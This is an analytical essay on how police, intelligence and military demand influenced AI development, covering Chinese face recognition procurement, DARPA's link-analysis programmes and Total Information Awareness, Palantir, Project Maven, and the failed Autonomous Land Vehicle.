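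The increase in commercial software held up in every test. One test checked whether reputation explained it by looking at new subsidiaries of parent groups that customers already knew the government trusted, since access to data could still be valuable to these subsidiaries. Firms with data-rich contracts also released more tools for storing and moving data, so they were learning to handle it. But allowing for firms' earlier experience with such tools hardly changed the result, which suggests that the data or the trained algorithms mattered in themselves.

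One of the other checks is less convincing. The economists compared all public security contracts with contracts from other public bodies, and again found more software among the firms with police work. They argue that the selection of stronger firms is unlikely to explain both results, because it often worked in opposite directions in the two comparisons. Their example, given in a footnote, is that firms with data-rich contracts have less capital than firms with data-poor ones ($13 million against $61 million). However, the paper's summary statistics show the reverse ($35.3 million against $19.9 million).

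In *Discussion of Beraja, Yang and Yuchtman (2021)*, Bombardini (2021) questioned the use of cameras per head. If Harbin, with 10.6 million people, had 100,000 cameras and Daqing, with 2.9 million, had 50,000, Daqing would count as richer in data, although Harbin would have twice as many cameras and far more faces to record. Beraja, Yang and Yuchtman chose the measure because, they argue, a dense network records the same person repeatedly, which makes better training data. They also report in the published version that the result holds with the total number of cameras.

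Bombardini's other main objection, which is harder to answer, is that bureaus that invest heavily in surveillance may be better at picking firms that are about to grow. Such firms may not look different beforehand, so neither their past output nor their age would reveal the problem. She also asked whether the government restricts what suppliers may do with its data. If it does, the benefit must come mainly from algorithms that the firms are allowed to keep.

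### Unrest and police purchases

*AI-tocracy* examines why police buy face recognition. Beraja and colleagues took 9,267 reports of protests, demands and threats in China between 2014 and 2020 from GDELT, a database that extracts events from news articles. They compared each prefecture's unrest in one quarter with its purchases in the next. An increase in unrest of one standard deviation (about 18 events) preceded an increase in police face recognition contracts of 0.2 standard deviations (0.7 contracts).

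A local economic shock might cause both unrest and police spending, so the researchers also used weather to estimate the effect of unrest. On a day when people are protesting elsewhere in China, a thunderstorm can influence whether a crowd gathers in a given city, but it gives the police no other obvious reason to buy software. A statistical procedure chose the best predictors of unrest from 18 weather measurements and their combinations. This method gave a larger estimated effect on purchases, 0.35 to 0.38 standard deviations. Police also bought more cameras after unrest, and departments that had bought face recognition hired fewer officers a year later, with a larger share of them in desk jobs.

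The economists also tested whether the software reduced unrest. The places with the most unrest buy the most software, so comparing places directly would mislead. The economists instead measured how strongly weather that favours protest led to actual protest. An increase of one standard deviation in the police's stock of face recognition software weakened that link by about a quarter. Software bought by schools or banks made no clear difference, and neither did cameras alone.

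This evidence is weaker than the evidence on purchases. In two of the four versions of the main test, the result is significant only at the 10% level. The event counts also depend on news coverage, and police who break up a protest early may keep it out of the news. The economists found similar patterns for protests, demands and threats, which censors probably treat differently, so censorship is unlikely to explain the whole result.

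Other researchers doubt that such systems give a government steady control. Face matchers and software that predicts who is a threat both need a threshold. According to *The Limits of Authoritarian AI* (2026), a low threshold leads to the repression of harmless people, who may then turn against the government, while a high one misses real opponents. The University of Georgia's *The "Calibration Dilemma"* gives the example of China's zero-COVID policy, whose monitoring flagged so many people as risks that it provoked unrest. Crooked Timber's *Fully automated data driven authoritarianism ain't what it's cracked up to be* (2023) cites research by Eddie Yang, then a doctoral student, to support a related worry that biased predictions may go uncorrected and get worse where few people can criticise the government openly. Neither argument contradicts an average fall in protests, but both make it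 risky to assume that the effect will last.

### More software and more exports

*AI-tocracy* calls a contract politically motivated if a public security body signed it after a quarter of above-median unrest in its prefecture. Within two years of their first such contract, suppliers had released about ten more software programs than they otherwise would have, an increase of 49%. About five of the additional programs were commercial.

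Firms that win work in a city with unrest may be unusual, so the economists compared them with firms whose first contract came from a hospital, school or other non-police body under the same conditions. The police suppliers still released 9.8 more programs, including 5.5 more commercial ones. After adjusting for firm size and contract value, the differences fell to 4.0 and 2.0 and were no longer statistically significant, although they were significant when the economists instead used unrest predicted from the weather. Beraja and colleagues consider this adjustment too strict because money is one way a contract helps a firm. That is a fair point about contracts in general, but the separate contribution of police data is still less certain.

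Police suppliers were also 3.2 to 3.9 percentage points more likely to start exporting. But only about 1% of the firms with politically motivated contracts exported between 2014 and 2021, so a few companies could strongly affect this estimate.

*Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) covers 1,636 face recognition deals between 2008 and 2021, of which Chinese firms made 250 and American firms 215. Autocracies and weak democracies were the importers in 44% of the Chinese deals but 24% of the American ones. They were more likely to buy from China in years of domestic unrest, a pattern that did not appear in mature democracies or in purchases from the United States. Foreign security demand may therefore have added to demand within China. The data come from company announcements and news reports and include the value of only about 5% of the deals,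 so the counts are a rough guide to the size of the trade.

### Distortion and crowding out

Money and engineers that go into face recognition are not available for other work. *AI-tocracy* tests whether this hurt firms that never won a government contract. It examines three groups: firms in places with unrest, firms near a contract winner, and firms with a sister company that had won a contract. None of the groups released significantly less software, and some released more. But all of these firms worked on face recognition, and the economists acknowledge that they cannot tell whether other branches of AI lost out.

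The 2021 working paper approaches the problem with a model of the whole economy, which the published version leaves out. Companies in the model choose between developing software that needs data and other products that do not. When the state spends more on surveillance, its cameras produce more data. Suppliers earn more from both government and commercial software, so more companies enter and growth rises. Innovation also shifts towards data-intensive software if

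ε ≥ (χ + β(χ − 1)) / (1 + β(χ − 1))

Here ε measures how readily buyers switch between commercial software and other products, χ how readily they switch between products of the same type, and β how much software production depends on data. For example, if χ is 3 and β is 0.5, the right-hand side is (3 + 1) / (1 + 1) = 2, so buyers would have to increase their relative use of software by at least 2% whenever its relative price fell by 1%.

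Faster growth does not necessarily leave people better off in this model, since they pay for the surveillance through taxes and may suffer from it directly. Beraja and colleagues also assume that government work takes no resources away from commercial software, because their firm-level results showed a net gain. The model therefore cannot test for such crowding out. Klarl et al. (2023), in *Authoritarian Surveillance, Innovation and Growth*, instead assume a government that taxes people to protect its own power. In their model, the economy relies too much on data and too little on research staff, though surveillance can reduce that distortion.

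A shift towards data-intensive software would be a form of steering, but the model treats all such software as one category, so it cannot show face recognition moving ahead of translation, for instance. Bombardini asked whether China really specialises in face recognition compared with other kinds of AI. The paper on exports partly answers this. China was far more likely than other countries to export face recognition, relative to its exports of technologies such as robots and genomic products, but the comparison does not include other kinds of AI.

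### Did police demand change the order?

These studies count programs, and a company can release many programs without making its matching more accurate. Beraja and colleagues describe most of the new products as small inventions. They studied a single industry, so their results cannot show whether face recognition matured before other capabilities.

Most Chinese police contracts for face recognition came after the main advance, which suggests that the police did not bring it about. In 2014 researchers at the Chinese University of Hong Kong, some of whom founded SenseTime that year, scored above 99% on Labeled Faces in the Wild, a test that Facebook and Google also used. They had trained their network on photographs of celebrities.

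Chinese companies became leaders in accuracy, taking the top four places in a ranking from NIST's tests reproduced in *AI-tocracy*. But Microsoft and NEC were also near the top, and neither is known to have relied on Chinese street video. If foreign rivals could reach similar accuracy within a year or two, police data made little difference to when software could match good photographs accurately. It may have mattered more for following people through poor video from many cameras, which NIST's tests of still photographs do not measure.

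Chinese security demand therefore seems mainly to have accelerated face recognition, by helping firms turn a recent advance into more products sooner. It probably also gave Chinese suppliers a larger share of the world market. It may also have influenced what was developed first, most plausibly inside the companies, where police contracts gave engineers a reason to work on crowds and street video before other uses of computer vision.

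### After the sanctions

In October 2019 the US government restricted exports of American technology to SenseTime, Megvii, Yitu and the camera maker Hikvision, among others, over the surveillance of Uyghurs and other Muslims in Xinjiang. In December 2021 it barred Americans from investing in SenseTime, which still listed its shares in Hong Kong that month.

SenseTime has since shifted its business toward generative AI, which includes language models. In 2021 its "smart city" division, which sold to local governments, brought in nearly half of its revenue. Generative AI brought in about 64% in 2024 and 77% in the first half of 2025. Sanctions explain only part of this shift, because many Chinese local governments were also short of money. Megvii withdrew its application to list in Shanghai in late 2024. Its co-founder Yin Qi became chairman of StepFun, which develops language models, in January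 2026.

National rules that took effect in June 2025 limit how Chinese companies may use face recognition on customers, but exempt research and algorithm training. Police demand has also expanded beyond face recognition. During 2025, police bureaus in several cities announced that they had installed language models from the Chinese company DeepSeek for tasks such as drafting documents and analysing case files. Hikvision began selling recorders that find footage from a written description, such as "a person in a red coat". DeepSeek had already developed its models with money from a hedge fund, High-Flyer, and released them for anyone to download, so police demand did not drive their development.

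## Link analysis and aerial video: tools built for surveillance

Link analysis searches large collections of records for hidden relationships between people, organisations and places. Aerial video analysis automatically detects people, vehicles and activities in footage from aircraft. Neither promised a mass market like that for dictation software or face unlock on phones. Security agencies wanted both for surveillance from the start, so if their demand affected which capabilities matured first, the effect should be easy to see here.

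### A search for connections

In February 2001 DARPA invited proposals for Evidence Extraction and Link Discovery (EELD), a programme to find loosely organised terrorist groups through scattered records. DARPA's *Evidence Extraction and Link Discovery (EELD) Program* (2001) divides the work into three parts. Evidence extraction would turn the text of reports into facts about relationships, such as who rents a flat from whom. Link discovery would start from a few known people and find others connected to them. Pattern learning would work out what a plot looks like from a handful of past cases. DARPA considered pattern learning the least mature of the three. It considered extraction the most mature because software could already pick out names accurately.

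In his 2002 talk *Evidence Extraction and Link Discovery Program*, Ted Senator, the programme's manager, explained why fraud detection software would not work for finding terrorists. Banks look for unusual behaviour, but a competent terrorist makes each purchase and journey look normal, so only the combination is suspicious. Senator compared the task to "finding dangerous groups of needles hidden in stacks of needle pieces". He planned to begin with police and intelligence reports, then gather more information about the people named in them and their associates.

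He hoped to extract relationships with 90% to 95% accuracy, which the best software already achieved for names. Even at that accuracy, a long chain of facts would often contain a mistake. If errors are independent and each fact is 90% reliable, a chain of four is entirely correct only 66% of the time (0.9⁴).

### Predicting a missing link

Alspector and Dietterich consider probabilistic relational models the most influential research in EELD. These models learn from databases with several connected tables, such as tables of people, companies and payments. Most earlier statistical methods needed a single table with one row per person, which loses much of the information about who is connected to whom. Other methods could learn logical rules from connected tables, but those rules could not represent probabilities.

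*Learning Probabilistic Relational Models* (Friedman, Getoor and colleagues, 1999) combined the two approaches. In its models, the probability that an item has some property can depend on the properties of items linked to it. For instance, the probability that someone is a money launderer may depend on the arrest records of that person's associates.

A later version of the models also predicts the links themselves. Suppose investigators have complete records on 10,000 pairs of people and know which pairs are business partners. The program counts how often partnership goes together with a shared address and a shared contact (the numbers are invented):

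| Shared address | Shared contact | Pairs | Partners | Probability of partnership |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 9,000 | 9 | 0.001 |
| No | Yes | 800 | 40 | 0.05 |
| Yes | No | 150 | 15 | 0.10 |
| Yes | Yes | 50 | 30 | 0.60 |

The program can apply these probabilities to any new pair. Say that Ann and Ben share an address, but the database does not show whether they are partners or have a contact in common. If other records put the chance of a shared contact at 30%, the probability of a partnership is

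0.3 × 0.60 + 0.7 × 0.10 = 0.25

If a phone bill then reveals a shared contact, the probability rises to 0.60, and the program can report a likely missing link.

The program can also choose which influences to include. It tries small changes and keeps those that improve a score, which rises with a better fit to the data and falls with complexity. From a database of about 11,000 films and 7,000 actors, the 1999 program learned that the type of role depended on the actor's gender and the film's genre.

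The method did not allow influences to run in a circle. This is no problem in genetics, because genes pass only from parent to child, but it was awkward for investigating groups, where two associates can each make the other look more suspicious. Daphne Koller of Stanford University, who wrote the 1999 paper with three other researchers, later developed versions that allow mutual influence, and EELD helped fund the work.

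### Which came first

Alspector and Dietterich write that DARPA created EELD in 2002, in the wake of the attacks of 11 September 2001, and that the programme launched probabilistic relational models. The documents contradict both statements. DARPA issued the call for proposals on 23 February 2001, more than six months before the attacks. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Total Information Awareness Programs*, EELD already had $17.3 million in fiscal 2001. In 2002, DARPA set up the Information Awareness Office, which took charge of the programme.

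The models are older still. Alspector and Dietterich cite a 2001 paper on them, but Friedman and colleagues had published the learning method in 1999. That version assumed the links were known. Koller, Getoor and others presented a version with uncertain links at a conference in the summer of 2001, when DARPA had barely had time to evaluate the first proposals for EELD.

DARPA did support the earlier work, through its High Performance Knowledge Base programme, and the Navy, the Army and private foundations also contributed. In a note printed with Alspector and Dietterich's history, Koller recalls that most researchers in that programme used logic and that her probabilistic methods were an outlier. The success of her methods led DARPA's managers to ask for probabilistic approaches in the call for EELD. Counterterrorism money then accelerated work that was already under way.

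### Congress ends Total Information Awareness

EELD became part of a larger plan, Total Information Awareness (TIA). John Poindexter, a retired admiral, wanted to combine tools from several DARPA programmes into a prototype that would detect terrorist plots in government and commercial records. DARPA requested $10 million in fiscal 2003 to join the parts and $137.5 million for all the programmes in Poindexter's office, including the TIDES translation research.

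The plan alarmed many people because it might have given the government access to records of ordinary purchases, journeys and medical care. It also had a technical problem, which the Congressional Research Service illustrated with a hypothetical database of a million records, 5,000 of which belonged to terrorists. If software flagged 30% of the terrorists and 30% of everybody else, investigators would have to check 200 cases for every terrorist they found.

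The example was meant to be optimistic, but software that flags terrorists and non-terrorists at the same rate is no better than random selection. A useful program might wrongly flag only 1% of non-terrorists, but it would still produce 9,950 false leads along with 1,500 terrorists, or about seven false leads per terrorist flagged. Experts thought the country probably had only hundreds of terrorists. If it had 500, there would be about 67 false leads for each one flagged.

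In February 2003 Congress demanded a detailed report on the project. DARPA's *Report to Congress regarding the Terrorism Information Awareness Program* (2003) gave the project a less alarming name, but in September Congress ended its funding and closed Poindexter's office. Senator Ron Wyden, a leading opponent, said "The lights are out" in Government Executive's *Congress funds Defense, kills Terrorism Information Awareness* (2003).

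The Congressional Record's *Conference Report on H.R. 2658, Department of Defense Appropriations Act, 2004* (2003) lists a few projects that DARPA could keep, including speech and text analysis in several languages. Evidence Extraction and Link Discovery (EELD) was not on the list. But Congress exempted "processing, analysis, and collaboration tools" for foreign intelligence, with details in a classified annex. Agencies could use these tools only abroad or against people who were not US citizens.

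Schneier (2006), in *NSA Warrantless Wiretapping and Total Information Awareness*, reports that two main parts of TIA were renamed Basketball and Topsail and moved to the Advanced Research and Development Activity, a research body at NSA headquarters and a forerunner of IARPA. According to Secrecy News (2003), the intelligence agencies already had a comparable programme, Novel Intelligence from Massive Data. The vote is weak evidence of how link analysis would have fared without security money, because some of the money and work moved out of public view.

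### Palantir and In-Q-Tel

Businesses had their own reasons to look for hidden relationships. In the 1990s a company called Systems Research and Development built software for Las Vegas casinos that could reveal, for example, that an employee shared an address with a known cheat. In-Q-Tel, the CIA's venture fund, invested in the company in 2001, and IBM bought it in 2005.

Palantir, founded in 2003, also took its approach from business. Its co-founder Peter Thiel had earlier co-founded PayPal, an online payments company that fought organised fraud with software that showed investigators how suspicious accounts were connected. Palantir adapted this idea for intelligence analysts. Its software converts records from different databases into a common set of people, accounts, phones and events, so that an analyst can start from one name and follow the links. Early versions left most of the judgement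 to the analyst, whereas EELD's researchers wanted software to estimate which links were missing. Palantir's product has no clear line of descent from their statistical models.

In-Q-Tel invested about $2 million in Palantir, compared with roughly $30 million from Thiel and his venture fund. It probably helped more by introducing Palantir to CIA analysts, who tried successive versions of the software and explained what was wrong with them. The CIA was Palantir's only customer for several years. In 2009 the bank JPMorgan Chase began using the software to investigate fraud and monitor employees. The aircraft maker Airbus later used a related product to solve production problems. By 2024 companies supplied about 45% of Palantir's $2.87 billion in revenue.

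Palantir is an unusually strong example of In-Q-Tel's influence, because intelligence analysts helped design the product before it had other customers. The fund usually has less influence. Charlie Greenbacker, who led its AI work, estimated that it supplies about one of every 15 dollars a start-up has (quoted in Tucker 2017). He acknowledged that AI start-ups did not necessarily need intelligence money, but thought a small investment could "bend all this toward the things we care about".

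The fund's choices included Celect, whose software predicted demand for retailers' products. When researchers gave it published news stories, it forecast worsening security news from Ukraine in early 2014. They ran the test after Russia had invaded, so the result is poor evidence that the software could give advance warning.

The agencies probably accelerated the spread of link analysis from fraud departments to general business software. They probably did not change the order in which capabilities matured, since banks, casinos and payment companies already wanted link analysis. Social networks soon wanted to find missing links too, and by 2008 Facebook was suggesting people its users might know.

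### More video than analysts could watch

In 2009 American drones over Iraq and Afghanistan recorded about 24 years' worth of video, nearly three times as much as in 2007. About 105 people working 2,000 hours a year could have watched all of it once (24 × 8,760 / 2,000), but the military needed many more because several analysts worked on each live feed. They had to describe what they saw, compare it with other intelligence and warn troops quickly. In 2010 General James Cartwright, vice-chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said that a Predator drone required 19 analysts and that one with a new wide-area camera would require about 2,000.

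An ordinary drone camera shows a small patch of ground, so its operator has to decide what to follow. A wide-area camera combines pictures from many sensors to record a whole town at once. DARPA's ARGUS-IS had 368 sensor chips and produced images of 1.8 billion pixels, enough to fill about 870 high-definition screens. The Air Force began using a wide-area system, Gorgon Stare, in Afghanistan in 2011. After a bombing, analysts could go back through a wide-area recording and trace a car to the house it had come from, but following cars by hand was slow.

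### DARPA's video programmes

DARPA had funded automatic surveillance before drones created this backlog. In its Video Surveillance and Monitoring programme, which began in 1997, Carnegie Mellon University linked cameras around its campus and tracked people and vehicles from one camera to the next. In 2008 DARPA started VIRAT, a programme to search archives of aerial video for activities such as loading a vehicle and to alert analysts when one appeared in a live feed. It then funded a programme for wide-area cameras and one called Mind's Eye, whose software was supposed to recognise 48 actions, including "chase" and "give", and describe them in words.

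VIRAT's contractors released a public dataset in 2011, with 29 hours of video and 23 types of event. Many researchers had been using short clips of an actor performing one action, such as waving. The new recordings, like real surveillance footage, included long stretches in which nothing relevant happened. IARPA later paid for a much larger collection, filmed over three weeks with about 100 actors at a closed site. NIST withheld part of it for public tests, so the agencies were again using the common task method.

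Internet companies soon had far more video. In 2017 Google's subsidiary DeepMind released Kinetics, a list of about 300,000 labelled YouTube clips. Each lasted around ten seconds, for a total of some 830 hours, nearly 30 times as much as VIRAT. Kinetics was better for learning common human actions, but few YouTube videos show distant people from above. Agency programmes therefore steered some researchers towards aerial footage that companies had little reason to study, while commercial data drove progress on video in general. But most analysts still had to watch drone video themselves until the Pentagon turned to commercial technology.

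### Project Maven

In April 2017 Robert Work, the deputy secretary of defense, set up Project Maven to bring commercial machine learning into military intelligence. Its first task was to find and label 38 kinds of object in drone video from the campaign against the Islamic State. Analysts began using the software in the field that December.

Most of the underlying technology came from outside the security agencies. Maven used the kind of neural networks that had transformed image recognition after 2012, and they ran on graphics processors originally designed for video games. Google helped the Pentagon use TensorFlow, its freely available machine-learning software. More than 3,000 Google employees signed a letter against the work, and in June 2018 the company said it would not renew the contract.

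The Pentagon had to supply Maven's aerial footage and pay people to label it, because a network trained on street-level photographs may not recognise a truck from several thousand metres up, especially in infrared. The project had more than 150,000 labelled images within its first year. Maven used existing methods, but it needed the agencies' own data to make them work on drone video.

Accuracy remained a problem. In 2024, officers in the Army's 18th Airborne Corps estimated that Maven correctly identified a tank about 60% of the time, and less than 30% of the time in snow, compared with 84% for soldiers. The software could still help by searching far more images than soldiers had time to examine.

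Palantir became the main contractor for Maven Smart System, which puts detections from drones, satellites and other sensors on a shared map. Officers also use it to manage lists of possible targets and match them with available weapons. In 2025 NATO bought a version, the Pentagon raised the limit on Palantir's contract to almost $1.3 billion, and the number of American users passed 20,000. In the 2026 war with Iran, American forces used the system to suggest and rank targets, with the help of Anthropic's language model Claude. In March 2026 the Pentagon decided to make Maven a permanent programme with its own budget.

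### How much vision research is about surveillance?

In a 2025 *Nature* study, Pratyusha Ria Kalluri, Abeba Birhane and colleagues tried to measure the connection between computer vision research and surveillance. They examined more than 19,000 papers published at a leading conference between 1990 and 2020, and more than 23,000 patents that cited them. Scimex's *Big Brother IS watching you!* reports that 90% of the papers and 86% of the patents in a random sample extracted data about humans.

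The researchers read 100 papers and 100 patents themselves, according to 404 Media's *How the “Surveillance AI Pipeline” Literally Objectifies Human Beings*, which describes an earlier version of the study. A program searched the rest for a list of surveillance-related words. The number of papers cited in surveillance patents rose more than fivefold from the 1990s to the 2010s. But the conference also grew much larger, so the rise alone does not show that researchers became more interested in surveillance.

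Close reading could catch relevant work that a search for "person" or "face" would miss, because papers often call people "objects". But the text of a paper or patent is weak evidence of why the work was done. The sample's 90% includes any extraction of human data, and the uses that Kalluri and colleagues describe include detecting pedestrians for automated cars. Luca Soldaini, one of the researchers, responds that police have requested footage from such cars. A harmless application can therefore assist surveillance later, but that does not make surveillance the reason for the research. Patent lawyers also have an incentive to list every conceivable use of an invention.

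A narrower definition gives a much lower figure. Acharya, Langenkamp and Dunham (*Trends in AI Research for the Visual Surveillance of Populations*, 2022) searched the titles and abstracts of about 260,000 English-language papers from 2015 to 2019 for six tasks, including face recognition, crowd counting and action recognition. Only 5.5% of the papers mentioned any of them. The search probably missed a good deal because it left out general tasks such as object detection, which Maven also needed. The gap between 5.5% and 90% comes largely from what the researchers counted, and neither figure shows who paid for the work. Trinity College Dublin names Microsoft as the top producer of surveillance-linked research in Kalluri's study, and Microsoft had many commercial uses for computer vision.

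Comparisons between tasks are more informative about security demand. About 6% of Chinese computer vision papers in 2019 concerned the six surveillance tasks, close to the world average, so large police purchases had not turned Chinese vision research as a whole towards surveillance. But Chinese researchers produced 56% of the papers on person re-identification, the task of recognising the same person in footage from different cameras. The number of papers on that task worldwide rose from 150 in 2015 to almost 600 in 2019. Shops can use it too, but police forces with thousands of street cameras have an obvious need for it, so security demand more plausibly steered research on this task than computer vision in general.

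## Strategic Computing and driverless vehicles: targets that were missed

Project Maven adapted vision methods that companies already had working. DARPA attempted something harder in 1983 with its Strategic Computing programme. It promised the armed forces machines that depended on software and computers nobody had yet built, and it set dates for them. The best known of these machines was a vehicle that would drive itself cross-country. DARPA cancelled it in 1988. Driverless vehicles became common as city taxis before armies used them routinely.

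### What DARPA promised

*Strategic Computing* (Roland and Shiman, 2002) puts the programme's cost at about $1 billion over eleven years, on top of DARPA's other spending on computing. DARPA commissioned the history but never gave Roland and Shiman full access to its records, and it withdrew its support before they finished.

Robert Kahn, who ran DARPA's computing office, wanted a programme that would improve chips, parallel computers (which run many processors at once) and AI software, and let the uses follow. Robert Cooper, the agency's director, thought that Congress would never pay for a "technology base". He wanted machines that a general could picture, with a target date for each. While Kahn was in hospital in September 1983, Cooper had Lynn Conway, a newly recruited computer scientist, rewrite the plan, which became DARPA's *Strategic Computing* (1983).

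The new plan had three military applications, one for each service, whose requirements were supposed to drive the research. The Army's self-driving vehicle would need computer vision. The Air Force's Pilot's Associate, an electronic crew member, would need speech recognition. The Navy's battle-management system would need to understand written English. All three would need expert systems, programs that apply rules collected from human specialists.

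DARPA had good political reasons for this pitch. *A Cautionary Tale on Ambitious Feats of AI* (Salisbury, 2020) explains that Congress had made the money conditional on concrete objectives and milestones. Japan had announced a rival AI project, the Fifth Generation, in 1982, and the Reagan administration was increasing defence spending. Gizmodo's *DARPA Tried to Build Skynet in the 1980s* quotes DARPA's promise to Congress of "completely autonomous land, sea, and air vehicles" for reconnaissance and attack.

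The demand for a driverless land vehicle came from DARPA, not from the soldiers who would use it, and the Army had not asked for one. Kahn had first proposed an underwater vehicle, but the Navy already had secret research in that area, so DARPA switched to land.

### The Autonomous Land Vehicle

The finished vehicle was supposed to travel 50 km across country at up to 60 km/h, find its way by landmarks, avoid obstacles and report what it had seen. DARPA estimated what this would take:

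| | Available in 1983 | Needed |
|---|---|---|
| Rules in the expert system | About 2,000 | About 6,500 |
| Rules applied per second | 50–100 | 7,000 |
| Instructions per second for vision | 30–40 million | 10–100 billion |

The vision computer therefore had to be between 250 and 3,300 times faster than existing machines, fit into less than half a cubic metre and use under a kilowatt of power. Clinton Kelly, who oversaw the applications, asked vision researchers what milestones would be reasonable and then added about 20%. They objected, and he settled for something in between.

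In August 1984 the aerospace company Martin Marietta won a $10.6 million contract to build the vehicle, with vision software from the University of Maryland. Its eight-wheeled machine was about three metres high and weighed eight tons. Roland and Shiman give these results:

| Date | Task | Result |
|---|---|---|
| May 1985 | Follow a paved road | 1,016 m in 1,060 seconds (about 3.5 km/h), with 870 m under visual control |
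| November 1985 | Drive at 10 km/h on straights and 3 km/h on a sharp curve, then turn round at a junction | Passed |
| Summer 1987 | Cross open country | Chose its own route from a digital map and avoided gullies, bushes and rocks |
| November 1987 | Follow a road and avoid obstacles | Top speed 20 km/h, average 14 km/h; passed plastic bins at up to 8 km/h |

DARPA claimed that the first run was a hundred times faster than any earlier autonomous vehicle. But a Japanese research car had followed white road markings at up to 30 km/h in 1977.

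On the first run, a program looked for the edges of the road in each picture from a video camera and calculated a line of points down the middle. A second program compared these points with those from earlier pictures. If the new points looked wrong, it substituted stored data. A third program compared the vehicle's position with the planned path and corrected the steering. The vehicle often moved faster than the computers could process the pictures, so part of the path was a guess.

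A camera picture is flat, so the software also had to work out how far away each point was. One version assumed that the ground was level. In that case, a camera at height h sees a point on the road at a distance of

distance = h / tan(angle below the horizontal)

If the camera is 3 m up and the point is 6° below the horizontal, the program places the point 28.5 m away. But if the road climbs at 3°, the point is only 3 / (tan 6° + tan 3°) = 19 m away. The program therefore overestimates the distance by half, and a road with parallel edges seems to widen as it rises.

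A version of the software for hilly ground failed on curves, and one that could handle both ran too slowly on the vehicle's computers. Shadows, patches of new asphalt and dirt on the road caused errors in the software, as did the glitter of low autumn sun on pebbles in the surface. The vehicle could behave differently from one day to the next on the same road. One obstacle-avoidance program worked on roads but not in a car park.

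In November 1987, after the vehicle had passed its latest test, a review panel met at the Denver test site. Takeo Kanade of Carnegie Mellon University complained that the project was "too much demo-driven" and that Martin Marietta was looking for existing techniques to get through each demonstration. DARPA dropped the milestones and offered the vehicle to researchers as a test bed, but few wanted to use it. The first phase had cost more than $13 million, and the test bed would cost another $3 million to $4 million a year. The Army still had no requirement for a robotic combat vehicle, and one officer noted that this one was huge, slow and painted white. DARPA cancelled the project in April 1988.

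### The pilot's assistant, the fleet planner and DART

The Air Force wanted the Pilot's Associate, and its own laboratory supervised the work. In a simulated flight in March 1988, Lockheed's version dealt with a stuck fuel valve, replanned a mission and advised on evasive action. According to an essay from the Good Science Project, it took 180 minutes to do what should have taken 30. Its separate expert systems sometimes gave the pilot conflicting advice. DARPA then told the developers to stop experimenting and deliver a product for existing aircraft. The final demonstration in 1992 was officially a success, but Carl Lizza, an Air Force officer who had managed the project, considered it a failure. No such system was operational by the end of the decade.

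Battle management went much better. Developers installed their computers near the Pacific Fleet's headquarters at Pearl Harbor, connected them to the data the staff used and let naval officers try each version. By 1987 an expert system that tracked ships' readiness could do in 90 minutes what had taken the staff 15 hours, and the Navy used it routinely. It was the first of five systems planned for the headquarters. A related system on the aircraft carrier *Carl Vinson* was useful in exercises but could not keep up with events.

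DART, a later addition to the programme, helped the military plan the movement of troops and supplies for the 1991 Gulf War. The best-known claim about DART is that it repaid 30 years of DARPA's AI spending within months. *ARPA and SCI*, a review of Roland and Shiman's book, traces this claim to a 2002 article by Hedberg, which attributes it to Victor Reis, DARPA's director at the time of the war. Roland and Shiman relay a more modest claim, that DART justified only what Strategic Computing had spent on AI. Reis ran the agency that had paid for the software, so he was not a neutral judge. As the review points out, a huge saving may also reflect the cost of war, or the Pentagon's poor logistics planning beforehand, more than the quality of the software.

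### Why the vehicle failed

Computing power in 1983 was clearly too low for the programme's goals. *ARPA and SCI* criticises Roland and Shiman for focusing on DARPA's managers when the real obstacles were technical. It argues that autonomous robots and expert systems failed because the problems were hard or needed computers that did not exist. Neural networks would not have saved the programme either, because computers were thousands of times too slow and datasets thousands of times too small.

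Strategic Computing missed its targets more because its methods did not scale than because computers were slow. Faster computers did arrive, partly thanks to the program's own work on parallel machines, but expert systems gained little from them. People had to write the rules by hand, large sets of rules became unmanageable, and the rules could not deal well with raw images. The road-following software had a similar weakness, because each kind of road seemed to need its own program. More computing power would have run these programs faster without making them work on new roads.

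The fixed dates made matters worse because Martin Marietta had to start building ahead of the research meant to supply it. DARPA signed its vision researchers between January 1985 and 1986. By then the company was already preparing for demonstrations, so it bought proven parts. It also ran more than 400 tests in the two months before one demonstration, which left little time to try the universities' software. Salisbury notes that observers had worried from the start about a plan that depended on scheduled breakthroughs, since one delay could hold up everything after it.

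Budget cuts also hurt the programme. In 1986 its main office lost almost a third of its Strategic Computing money, and the vehicle project received fewer parallel computers than expected. Roland and Shiman conclude that the programme failed "for want of connection" between its parts, though they concede that it "went where the technology allowed".

A comparison of the three applications supports the technical explanation. All three had the same sponsor and plan, but only battle management entered regular service. The Navy's enthusiasm helped, but the Air Force was also keen on its project. The Navy's planners had an easier task because the positions and condition of ships were already in a database, whereas the land vehicle had to extract everything it needed from pictures.

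The Good Science Project disputes that the vehicle project failed. It argues that judging the vehicle as a military product "largely misses the point", because the work forced researchers to test their ideas outdoors and showed DARPA which of them to support. Its best evidence is Navlab, a van that Carnegie Mellon built with Strategic Computing money. Navlab didn't have to pass yearly public demonstrations, so its researchers could run it at walking pace or slower and try risky methods. In 1988 Dean Pomerleau, a graduate student at Carnegie Mellon, published ALVINN, a small neural network that took in a picture of the road and output a steering direction. It learned from about 1,200 simulated images instead of following hand-written rules about edges. In 1995 a successor steered a later Navlab vehicle for 98% of a journey from Washington to San Diego, while people worked the accelerator and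 brake.

This is a real achievement of the programme, but it owes little to the milestones, and Strategic Computing's managers had largely discounted neural networks. Progress on roads also did not depend on DARPA's money. In 1987 a van built by Ernst Dickmanns's group at the German armed forces' university in Munich reached 96 km/h on an empty stretch of motorway, and European carmakers then supported further work. DARPA probably accelerated research on driverless vehicles, but Dickmanns's group was ahead of the vehicle on which DARPA had spent the most.

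### The Grand Challenges

Congress made the next large demand in the defence authorisation act for fiscal 2001, which set a goal that one third of the military's operational ground combat vehicles be unmanned by 2015. Existing contractors were not on course to meet this goal, so DARPA announced a race, open to almost any American team, with a cash prize.

| Race | Course | First prize | Entrants | Result |
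|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2004 | About 229 km of desert | $1 million | 106 applied, 15 qualified | Nobody finished; Carnegie Mellon got furthest, at about 12 km |
| October 2005 | About 212 km of desert | $2 million | 195 applied, 23 reached the final | Five finished; Stanford won in 6 hours 54 minutes |
| November 2007 | About 97 km of streets on a disused air base | $2 million | 89 applied, 11 reached the final | Six finished; Carnegie Mellon won, Stanford came second |

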